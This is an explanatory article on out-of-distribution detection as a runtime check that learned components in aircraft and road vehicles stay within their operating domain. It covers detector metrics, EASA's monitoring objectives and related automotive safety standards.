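# Out-of-distribution detection as a runtime check that a learned component stays in its operating domain

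## What a domain monitor is and how its accuracy is measured

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Its test results describe its behaviour only under the conditions tested. A domain monitor is a runtime check that raises an alarm when the component's inputs, or the conditions around it, leave the range it was designed for or the range its training data covered. Much of the research on such checks is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

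In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to draw a box around the runway in synthetic images of a landing approach, a first step towards estimating an aircraft's position from its camera images. Their specification limited the network to clear daylight, with no fog or rain. They counted an error when the network missed a runway or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images, all of runways absent from training. When they added simulated fog to the same images at three increasing strengths, the error rate rose to 24.2%, 26.1% and 29.3%.

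*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes a larger network of the same family, trained on clear images to spot drones from the ground. Its standard detection score fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest simulated fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. This drop can't be compared directly with the seemingly modest rise in the previous experiment, because the two used different measures and different fog, but nobody could have predicted either outcome from the clear-weather results.

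A test result is an average over a sample, and it estimates the error rate on further inputs drawn in the same way. The foggy images were not drawn that way, so the 20.2% figure does not apply to them. The network was still usually right about them, but the test result gave no grounds for expecting that. The component's own confidence is not a dependable warning either, because neural-network classifiers tend to give confident answers on anomalous inputs, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich noted in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018).

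This matters for the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a safety case's claims hold only under the conditions it assumes, so a system in service needs a way to detect when it has left those conditions. How much does a monitor add to the argument for a component with a bounded task, such as finding a runway? Does any of this apply to language models, which take text as input and often have no written limit on their use?

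### The operating domain and the training distribution

The operating domain is the set of conditions a component is designed to work in. Standards and regulators call it the operational design domain, a term that began in the car industry. For the runway task, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, limited approaches to a cone between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. They also required a fully visible runway with standard striped markings at its threshold. Because the domain is a written specification, engineers can change it by editing the text. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, allowed a pitch of −15 to +5 degrees, where the earlier domain had allowed −8 to 0,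 and admitted airports with several runways.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training data can be considered a sample. It reflects everything about those data, including the texture of the imagery and the choice of airports. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not come from this distribution, either because its appearance has changed, as in fog, or because it contains something absent from training. Nobody specifies the distribution and it is unknown, so a detector has to work from the dataset.

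An input can be inside the training distribution but outside the operating domain, and the reverse also happens. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 images of a public training set against the landing cone, only 64% lay inside. They discarded the rest, but for a network trained on the whole set, many in-distribution inputs would have been outside the operating domain. Bougacha and colleagues found the opposite case. They rendered the same landing scenarios, under the same written conditions, with five tools, some based on satellite pictures and some on flight simulators. A network trained only on images from one simulator, X-Plane, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four sources.

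Engineers can narrow the gap by writing the domain more carefully, but they can't close it. Cappi and colleagues tried to restate their domain as properties of images. They started from the infinite set of all images that a camera could record during landings on a very large set of runways, and called that set unexploitable. Geometry translates fairly well, because the position of the aircraft and the optics of the camera fix where the runway can appear in the picture. Weather is harder to translate because it has to become a range of contrast and brightness, and engineers must justify each such substitution. Even then, a list of ranges cannot specify what X-Plane's runway textures look like.

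Hodge and colleagues illustrate the possible mismatches with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the domain but poorly covered by the data. The detector may also have failed to learn a particular sign because of the training settings its developers chose, in which case it makes errors even on ordinary images of that sign.

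Leaving the operating domain is therefore only loosely associated with making mistakes, and the strength of the association varies. In the runway experiment, the shares that Dario and colleagues report imply nearly the same error rate on test images outside the landing cone (about 22%) as on those inside it (about 20%). *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference in flight tests of a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. The domain allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. In a labelled sample of images from all flights, 74% of the detector's boxes were correct and it found 51% of the people. For images inside the domain, the figures were 96% and 87%. The team had deliberately flown some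 missions well outside the limits, at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so the size of the improvement partly reflects how extreme those missions were.

A domain monitor can check operating conditions, inputs or both. Torens and colleagues compared readings from the drone's other sensors with the written limits. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor that uses a sequence of recent observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its domain. Alternatively, a monitor can compare the input itself with the training data. A designer might want both kinds of check. For example, the specification of Dario and colleagues excludes fog, but the dataset records no weather, so their check on operating conditions covered only the aircraft's position and attitude. Detecting fog would have required another check, such as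 one on the image.

### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors that examine the input compute a score s(x), a single number for how unusual the input x looks, and raise an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. The main difficulty is choosing s and t.

Torens and colleagues give a simple example. For one flight, they put three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens to imitate a blurred sensor. They then measured the share of each image made up of edges by running a standard edge filter over a greyscale copy and counting the pixels where it responded strongly. Blur removes edges, so one minus this share serves as a score that rises when the image looks wrong. The edge share was at most 0.01 in every taped image and at least 0.1 in every image from the untaped flights they compared. The scores were therefore at least 0.99 for taped images and at most 0.90 for untaped ones, so a threshold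 of 0.95 separates them without error. Brightness, saturation and a measure of contrast overlapped too much to be useful. The result comes from one artificial fault at one airfield, and anyone choosing 0.95 would already have seen both sets of images.

### Measuring a detector on ten images

The scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs usually overlap, so the detector misses some OOD inputs and raises alarms on some in-distribution ones. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that do. Suppose two detectors, A and B, score five clear images and five foggy ones, with clear weather as the training distribution. The numbers are invented.

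| Image | Weather | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | clear | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | clear | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | clear | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | clear | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | fog | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 7 | fog | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | fog | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | fog | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | fog | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With t = 0.55, detector A scores four of the five foggy images above the threshold, so its detection rate is 80%. It also scores one of the five clear images above the threshold, so its false alarm rate is 20%. Lowering t can raise either rate but never reduces it. Neither rate depends on how common fog is, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If ten images in a thousand were foggy, detector A would raise 8 true alarms and 198 false ones.

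AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate as t moves from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five images of each kind, there are 25 pairs. Under detector A, image 6 outscores three clear images, image 7 outscores four, and the remaining three each outscore all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 pairs, giving an AUROC of 22/25 = 0.88.

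The false alarm rate at 95% detection evaluates a detector at a single threshold t, the highest at which it still catches at least 95% of the OOD inputs. With only five foggy images, 95% means all five, so detector A's threshold must be just below 0.40. Detector A then raises false alarms on images 4 and 5, a rate of 40%.

Detector B also has an AUROC of 0.88, because image 6 now outscores two clear images and the other four foggy images outscore all five, which again gives 22 pairs. But B's threshold must be below 0.25 to catch image 6, and its false alarm rate at 95% detection is 60%. If catching four of the five foggy images were enough, B would be much the better choice, with no false alarms against A's 20%. AUROC does not reflect these differences, which matter because a detector in service runs at one threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) makes this point about detectors for agents trained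 by trial and error, although in its tests the two measures favoured the same detector for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly.

Real detectors can perform much like the invented ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a common baseline on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. The baseline flags an input as unusual when the classifier's confidence in its top answer is low. Its AUROC was 0.893, and when set to detect 95% of unusual inputs, it also flagged 34.9% of ordinary photographs.

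Published figures need careful reading because papers use two opposite conventions under nearly the same name. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, as in the calculation above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *In or Out?* (2023) count in-distribution inputs as the positives. In these two papers, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the toy set, that threshold is t = 0.70, where no clear image raises an alarm. Detector B then accepts one foggy image in five, so its rate is 20% under this convention and 60% under the other. Detector A's rate happens to be 40% under both.

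A detection rate also depends on which OOD inputs the tester collected. Dario and colleagues' image check raises an alarm when an image's brightness, saturation, entropy or edge content falls in the extreme tails of the training data. The shares they report add up to 19% of the unaltered test images flagged. This is a rough stand-in for the check's false alarm rate, since the aircraft was outside the landing cone in about a fifth of those images. The check flagged 40% of images in the lightest fog, 79% in the middle grade and 95% in the thickest. With the same thresholds, it flagged only 19% of images under a medium-strength blur resembling frosted glass, no more than without blur, while the runway network's errors rose to 38.6%.

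## What aviation and automotive guidance asks for

Dario and colleagues decided themselves which image properties to check and where to set the thresholds. A company that wants to put a learned component on an aircraft also has to convince a certifying authority, which in the European Union is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue came out in March 2024, sets out much of what the agency expects of a domain monitor.

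The concept paper has no legal force. EASA offers it as a first set of usable objectives, which the agency can apply to individual certification projects until formal rules exist. The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2), and only components that stop learning before approval. Each objective states what the applicant should achieve, and some come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how EASA expects the applicant to achieve it.

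### A domain for the system and a domain for the component

EASA defines the operational domain as the conditions in which a whole system "is specifically designed to function as intended", in line with a written description of how people will use it. Such a system might be a landing aid with its cameras, displays and conventional software. The operational design domain, or operating domain, is the equivalent for the learned component. EASA calls this component the AI/ML constituent, and it includes the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.

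The agency wants both because the conditions engineers normally specify for an aircraft system are too coarse to guide the choice of training data. The component's domain can add parameters that engineers would not list for the whole system, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. Its ranges can also be narrower, with stricter weather limits for example. Occasionally a range is wider than the system needs, because training on a wider range improves the model. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

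When a component's domain is narrower than the system's, the system has to work in some conditions the component was not designed for. For example, if a landing aid must operate in light rain but its runway network was designed for dry weather, something else has to supply the runway's position in light rain. EASA therefore expects different responses at the two boundaries. When an input is outside the component's domain but still inside the system's, other functions should keep delivering the intended behaviour. When it is outside the system's domain, the intended function is no longer possible, and alerts and procedures have to keep the flight safe. A monitor that reports only "unusual input" does not give the system enough information to choose between these responses.

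### The monitoring objectives

The objectives that bear most directly on a domain monitor are the following.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Written requirements for the component, covering the monitoring of its operating domain and performance, the detection of OOD inputs, and data recording | None |
| EXP-05 | The ability to monitor that inputs are inside the operating domain, in both range and distribution | None |
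| EXP-06 | The ability to monitor that outputs are within the specified performance limits | None |
| EXP-07 | The ability to monitor that confidence in the outputs is at the specified level | The system computes a level of confidence |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of these three checks | Covered by the general rules on recording |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions that tell the user how to handle the monitor's results | None |
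| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, early enough for the user to correct them | None |

Objective EXP-05 comes closest to defining a domain monitor, and its wording covers more than a list of limits. EASA defines the operating domain as a set of parameters, with the range of each and the distribution of values within that range. An input can therefore be acceptable by itself even when the stream it belongs to has left the domain.

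Suppose, for example, that the specification allows landings by day and at dusk, with an assumed 5% at dusk. The runway network makes errors on 5% of daytime images and 30% of dusk images, so its expected error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%. An airline then uses the aircraft on an evening route, where 40% of landings are at dusk. Every landing is still within the permitted range, but the expected error rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%.

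A range check can raise an alarm on a single image, but a distribution check needs many images, because one dusk landing is no evidence that dusk landings have become too common. The objective doesn't specify how many inputs to compare or how large a difference should count as a departure.

EASA also expects the applicant to look for slow changes of this kind after flights, in a process called continuous safety assessment. The applicant records operational data and checks, among other things, whether the inputs have drifted from what the designers assumed. Under a separate objective, SA-03, the applicant sets its own target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. This assessment can reveal that the evening route is a problem, but it happens too late to warn a pilot during an approach.

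Objectives EXP-06 and EXP-07 concern outputs and are harder to meet than they appear. During a landing, the system has no correct answer to compare its output with, so it cannot measure its own error rate. It can check that an output is plausible or agrees with another sensor. It can also report the network's confidence, but networks tend to be confident on anomalous inputs too.

### Departures that no listed parameter covers

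EASA's glossary distinguishes two ways data can fall outside the intended domain. An outlier is outside the permitted range of at least one listed parameter. A novelty is within every listed range, but would be outside the domain if the engineers had described it correctly, with at least one more parameter. For example, the landing cone defined by Cappi and colleagues ends at 3 nautical miles, so an approach at 4 nautical miles would be an outlier.

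EASA's work with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software using neural networks, includes a likely example of a novelty. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture in which an aircraft-detection network has labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. A specification based on altitude, weather and time of day would not exclude the picture.

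By definition, a monitor that checks only the listed parameters cannot detect a novelty. This is presumably why objective DA-02 lists OOD detection separately from monitoring the operating domain. Range checks alone, however accurate, meet only part of what EASA asks for.

### What the means of compliance leave open

In the safety assessment part of the concept paper, EASA expects applicants to handle data from outside either domain with one or more of three measures: monitoring that detects the departure, functions that take over from the component, and functions that keep the whole system safe. EASA regards monitoring as fairly simple when the inputs are a few sensor readings or a table of values. It expects much more difficulty with images, video and language, and suggests that techniques such as an OOD discriminator "could be envisaged".

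None of this guidance sets a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a maximum delay before an alarm, and EASA does not specify which unfamiliar inputs a test must include. The wording of EXP-05 does not exclude a monitor like the image check of Dario and colleagues, which flagged blurred images no more often than unaltered ones. An EASA certification team might well reject such a monitor, but it would have to rely on its own judgement.

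The choice of parameters is also open. EASA expects them to come from industry standards and asks suitable experts to check whether the list is correct and complete. Experts can find a missing weather condition, but they are much less likely to find that a network has learned to associate cones with helicopters.

EASA left these gaps knowingly and planned to fill in the means of compliance from research, discussions in certification projects and industry standards. The main one is a joint standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment, and ARP6983 by SAE, a standards body that began with the car industry. It is meant to describe a development process for aircraft products that use machine learning. The drafting group was still working on it when Issue 02 came out, and its target dates have slipped.

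### What an out-of-distribution test can establish

Cima and colleagues use a formula to show why a safety argument needs the monitor. Their report, from a joint EASA and Daedalean project that ran from July 2020 to May 2021, uses Daedalean's camera system for spotting other aircraft as its example. It is not binding advice.

Let X be the distribution of inputs in operation, and let m measure the component's error on one input. The guarantee they want from the development process has the form

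E[m] < E_in + ε, for inputs drawn from X.

Here E[m] is the average error in operation, E_in is the average error measured in development, and ε, which shrinks as the dataset grows, is an allowance for the difference between seen and unseen data. The guarantee assumes that the development data and the inputs in service are both fair samples from X. A check for OOD inputs tests the assumption about inputs in service.

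Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the guarantee limits errors to 1 input in 1,000, but 1% of inputs in service come from somewhere other than X. Nothing limits the error rate on those inputs, so a cautious analyst assumes the component gets them all wrong. The overall error rate could then be 0.99 × 0.1% + 1% ≈ 1.1%, eleven times the guaranteed figure. A monitor that catches 90% of those inputs reduces this to 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.1% ≈ 0.2%. About half of the remaining errors come from inputs the monitor missed, so the safety argument depends on the 90% figure as much as on the component's test results.

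Cima and colleagues treat any such check as a statistical test that won't give a definite answer, and engineers should know its false alarm and detection rates. Images make the test difficult because a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the images a camera could actually take over Switzerland, for example, occupy a small and irregular part of the space of all possible images.

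The usual solution is to reduce each image to a few numbers, such as brightness, and test those. Images from the right distribution have brightness values from the right distribution too, so a mismatch in brightness is evidence that the images come from elsewhere. A match proves little, because images from an unfamiliar source can be just as bright as familiar ones. A passed test is stronger evidence when the numbers retain more of the relevant information.

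Cima and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the numbers. The first is for engineers to pick them by hand. They suggest average brightness, contrast (the standard deviation of the greyscale pixel values) and entropy, which indicates how much texture an image has. For traffic detection, they recommend measuring these in separate parts of the image, since another aircraft may occupy only a small patch of sky. Hand-picked measures are easy to understand and have a clear expected range, but people choose them according to their own preconceptions and can handle only a few.

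The alternative is to learn the reduction from data, for example with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers can measure how much information it preserves from the quality of the rebuilt images, but it is harder to say what the compressed numbers mean or what their distribution should be.

They also warn against using software to brighten a dark image until its average brightness is back within the permitted range. The brightened image may still hold less information than one taken in good light. In that case it is still outside the operating domain, but in a property that the monitor may not be tracking.

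The report gives another reason to detect departures instead of relying on later processing to smooth out the resulting errors. Many aircraft systems use a filter to combine a detector's outputs over successive frames, which averages out isolated mistakes. The standard filters assume that errors in different frames are unrelated. Cima and colleagues point out that a network is likely to make errors on several frames in a row when it operates in conditions where it had little training data. A filter would treat these errors as consistent evidence.

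### How much safety a monitor can supply

Cima and colleagues examine ASTM F3269-17, an American standard for unmanned aircraft. Roughly, it uses a trusted monitor to watch an untrusted function and hand control to a trusted backup when something goes wrong. If the monitor could catch every failure, a designer might not need to show that the function itself is reliable. EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

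Their objections are practical. The backup must be able to reach a safe state, but there may not be one. A car or a taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but stopping on a motorway or a runway may be dangerous. Recognising the danger can also be as hard as the original task. A monitor that decides whether a neural network has missed an aircraft must itself be able to find aircraft, and the designers would do better to put that extra capability into the network. Switching between the two controllers can introduce new failures. Finally, even a perfect monitor guarantees only that failures will be detected, so the landing aid might still fail too often to be useful.

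Despite these concerns, Cima and colleagues consider OOD detection essential because the component's performance guarantee depends on it. They conclude that the neural network, the filter and the OOD monitor should together have a relatively high assurance level, and that wrapping them in a trusted monitor should not lower that level.

### Assurance levels and detectors that learn without labels

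An assurance level sets how rigorously a manufacturer must develop an item, given how serious its failure would be. For airborne equipment, the levels in the concept paper run from A, the strictest, to D. In components that use supervised learning, where the training data come with correct answers, EASA will at first accept no item above level C. For unsupervised learning, where the data come without those answers, it will accept only level D. The agency explains that the means of compliance for unsupervised methods are less mature, particularly the methods for bounding errors on unseen data. It also forbids manufacturers to lower the level of any item inside a learned component, and it intends to revisit these limits as experience grows.

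On its plain wording, the limit on unsupervised learning also applies to a monitor that is itself a learned model. The limit has no exemption for monitors, and EASA treats software as conventional only if it contains no machine-learned model. An autoencoder normally learns from images without labels, and Cima and colleagues class it as unsupervised. On this reading, an autoencoder used as a monitor could be no higher than level D, even if the network it monitors is at level C.

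This conflicts with the view that the monitor is an essential part of the safety argument. A designer can work around this in a few ways, each with a drawback. EASA allows separate learned components in one subsystem to have different levels, so the autoencoder could be level D beside a level C network. The safety argument could then rely on the autoencoder's alarms only as far as level D permits.

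In one example from the report by Cima and colleagues, an aircraft taxied along a runway's centreline with the help of a neural network. A monitor could stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation placed it too far off the line, if the network's output differed greatly from that of a conventional vision algorithm, or if an autoencoder flagged the image as unusual. The engineers did not regard the autoencoder as a trusted component and did not use it to enforce safety.

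Alternatively, the designer can avoid unsupervised learning. A program that compares brightness with fixed limits contains no learned model, even if engineers derived the limits from training images. A detector that uses only the supervised network's confidence adds no new model, so it would presumably come under the limit for supervised learning. The assurance rules therefore favour simple measures and confidence scores, which are easier to certify but do not necessarily detect more.

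### The aviation rules in preparation

EASA is preparing binding rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking project, sets out four stages. The agency will write a general framework in response to the EU's AI Act, then general means of compliance and guidance, then rule changes for the areas of aviation named in the Act, and finally rule changes for other areas. The document names Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis for this work.

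EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

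The monitoring objectives of Issue 02 are therefore the starting point for the rules, and the final wording could still change. Certification projects have been under way at the same time. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said a learned traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

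The agency has also extended its guidance to systems with more authority. AVweb reports that a new version of the concept paper, released in June 2026, covers Level 3 systems, or "advanced automation", and components trained by trial and error. The person using such a system may be remote or absent altogether, but objectives EXP-18 and EXP-19 depend on somebody receiving the alarm and acting on it. With nobody there, the system has to respond by itself, so the quality of the backup becomes much more important.

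### Road vehicles

EASA adapted its definition of the operating domain from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. Neither the aviation guidance nor the main automotive documents set a detection rate or a false alarm rate for an input monitor.

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It requires the manufacturer to have a process for monitoring vehicles after release. This process corresponds to EASA's continuous safety assessment, and a manufacturer could run it without checking individual inputs on board.

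ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety measures for AI in road vehicles, both during development and in operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. It calls for an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI system, and lets developers choose the measures that support it.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case has to address, graded from mandatory to recommended. Those topics include how the vehicle recognises that it has left its operating domain and what it does then. The manufacturer chooses the method and has to justify it.

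The University of York's AMLAS method, from 2021, is guidance on building a safety case for a learned component and has no regulatory status. Its stages run from safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. In the deployment stage, the developer considers how the surrounding system will tolerate wrong outputs and check that the assumptions about the operating environment still hold.

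Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS from beginning to end in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2022). SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its learned component combines a network that finds pedestrians in camera images with an autoencoder that checks for OOD inputs. The safety case supports the claim that this component meets its safety requirements within a deliberately minimal operating domain. The evidence includes the data specification, training records and test results. The team published the system and the safety case for others to reuse. Since the images and tests came from simulation, the claim does not extend to real roads.

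Unlike the monitors described so far, the autoencoder in SMIRK is meant to stop the car from braking for something that is not a person. If the network reports a pedestrian but the object looks too unlike the training data, the system does not brake. This protects against needless emergency stops, which can cause rear-end collisions, but the system might also ignore a real pedestrian who looks unusual. An alarm makes a system safer only if the response to it is safe, and here both braking and not braking carry a risk.

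The table compares the documents on monitoring.

| Document | Status | What to monitor | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024; a newer version came out in June 2026 | Inputs (range and distribution), outputs and confidence; OOD inputs | Safety assessment and records; no performance figures for the monitor |
| CoDANN II | Project report, not binding | Whether inputs in service come from the expected distribution | Statistical analysis like that for the main function |
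| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 | Issue 02 is the starting point | Means of compliance in preparation |
| ISO 21448 | International standard | Vehicles in the field after release | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | The AI system during operation | Assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | American standard | Departure from the operating domain | Safety case covering the listed topics |
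| AMLAS | University guidance | Assumptions about the operating environment | Safety case for the component |

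## Choosing which departures to catch

None of these documents lists the unfamiliar inputs a monitor has to catch, so the designer has to choose them. A monitor can't react to every difference from the training data, because no two landings produce the same picture. The choice depends mainly on whether the component copes with a given difference and whether there is evidence that it does.

### Changes in appearance and changes in content

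Let x be an input and y its correct answer. Let p be the distribution the training data were drawn from and q the distribution in service. Researchers usually divide departures from p into covariate shifts and semantic shifts.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not:

q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x).

In aviation, fog over a runway is an example, because it changes the picture but not where the runway is in it. Hodge and colleagues give a road example, in which a vision model trained on daytime images is then used at night. A change only in how often conditions occur also counts, as on the evening route where dusk landings became more common.

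A semantic shift introduces content that was absent from training. For a classifier, some class y has q(y) > 0 although p(y) = 0. A traffic-detection network trained only on aeroplanes and helicopters would face a semantic shift if it encountered a hot-air balloon. A car's sign reader would face one if a country introduced a new sign, and if the reader had no label for that sign, any label it gave would be wrong.

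Hodge and colleagues also count concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, as a form of semantic shift. In Britain, a white disc with a black diagonal bar means the national speed limit applies. If the government lowered that limit, a sign reader that outputs the old number would be wrong about pictures identical to its training images. Comparing inputs with the training data cannot reveal this kind of shift.

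Some departures are hard to classify as semantic or covariate shift. For example, airports mark a closed runway with large crosses. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift by class, so the cross would be a covariate shift, because "runway" is a class the network knows. Dario and colleagues count new attributes of known classes as semantic, which would make the cross a semantic shift. Which classification fits depends on the task. A box around the closed runway is still correct if the network only has to locate the runway, but any box is wrong if the landing aid treats it as a place to land.

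Yang and colleagues describe a similar case. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. It would then treat a cat as an unusual animal, even though cats are a new class if the task is to tell dogs from vehicles.

A change in appearance can also be strong enough to destroy the content. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show a photograph of a dog brightened until little of it is left, and ask whether "dog" is still the right label. The same question arises for a runway in very thick fog. For each departure, a designer should record whether the correct action for the whole system has changed, because that matters more to a safety argument than the category of departure.

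### When to tolerate a change

A good component tolerates mild changes in appearance, so a detector that flags all of them throws away many correct outputs. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. As they raised the brightness in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

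Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes cost. Let e be the component's error rate under some condition, and suppose that an error that gets through is k times as bad as a correct output needlessly rejected. Rejecting everything under that condition is better than accepting everything when

k × e > 1 − e, or equivalently e > 1/(1 + k).

With k = 3 the limit is 25%, so the monitor should accept the first step (19.6% errors) and reject the second (44.8%). With k = 9 the limit is 10%, so it should reject both. The images alone don't determine the right limit. For many aircraft functions k would be far larger. With k = 99 the limit is 1%, and the error rate of Dario and colleagues' runway network exceeds that even in clear weather.

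Conversely, a detector tuned to ignore appearance may not flag fog, and it then misses all the errors that the runway network makes in fog.

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. This aim is sensible when the component itself handles covariate shift well. In a landing aid, the detector should ignore only the changes in appearance that tests show the component can handle.

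### What common detectors respond to

A designer who wants to catch new content may get a detector that mostly reacts to appearance. Yang and colleagues investigated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers usually learn 1,000 of its roughly 21,000 classes. The researchers wanted photographs of new classes that otherwise looked like the training images, so they took them from the remaining classes.

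Building ImageNet-OOD required removing many candidate classes whose images showed training classes or were easily confused with them. "Frozen dessert" contains pictures of ice cream, which is a training class. Violas are almost indistinguishable from violins, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver. Selecting classes by hand took 20 hours, and checking the images took another 6. The final dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

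They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. One comparison set photographs of new classes against sketches of familiar ones. A detector of new content should score the new classes as more unusual, with an AUROC near 1. All nine had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that more often than not they scored a sketch of a familiar object as more unusual than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. The baseline that uses the classifier's confidence reached 0.464, and a detector that measures distance to the nearest training images in the network's internal feature space reached 0.263.

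Small changes to an image could have a large effect on a detector's score. A detector called ViM rated a photograph of an ostrich as more normal than 99% of the new-class photographs. Zooming in on the ostrich lowered that figure to 61.6%, although the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence.

They also ran detectors on networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so a detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on the new-class photographs, but they still scored heavily blurred images as unusual and noisy ones as normal. Some of their response to appearance therefore comes from the structure of the network and the statistics of the images, rather than from what the network has learned.

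When the researchers compared new classes with ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best newer detector beat the confidence baseline by less than 0.01 in AUROC (0.807 against 0.798). On an older test set, the best gain had been 0.055. Yang and colleagues suggest that older sets may contain hidden differences in appearance that detectors use. These results come from photograph classifiers and may not carry over exactly to runway detection, but a designer can't assume that a high published AUROC means a detector can recognise new content.

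*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), offers an explanation. Most of these detectors use signals from a classifier that learned only to separate its own classes. Those signals indicate whether the classifier is uncertain or its internal features are atypical, which is different from whether the input is new. The researchers also found that the most useful features depend on the departure. When they kept only the features that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images, one common detector's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But features chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on textures and plants. A designer who doesn't know which departure will occur can't choose the best features for it.

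Models with broader training do better. Adaloglou and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Their method finds dictionary words that describe the training images, treats the remaining words as descriptions of unfamiliar content, and checks which group an input matches better. It reached an AUROC of 0.915 on ImageNet-OOD. Its average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images fell only from 0.946 to 0.925 when sketches replaced the ordinary photographs of familiar classes, so the tendency to flag sketches largely disappeared. CLIP's training data probably include many sketches and many of the supposedly new objects. Using CLIP on an aircraft would add a second, much larger learned component that needs its own assurance.

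Even a detector that catches both kinds of shift may not reveal which has occurred. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the right response often depends on the kind of shift. They prove that whenever different inputs can share a score, some different departures have the same distribution of scores, so no threshold can tell them apart.

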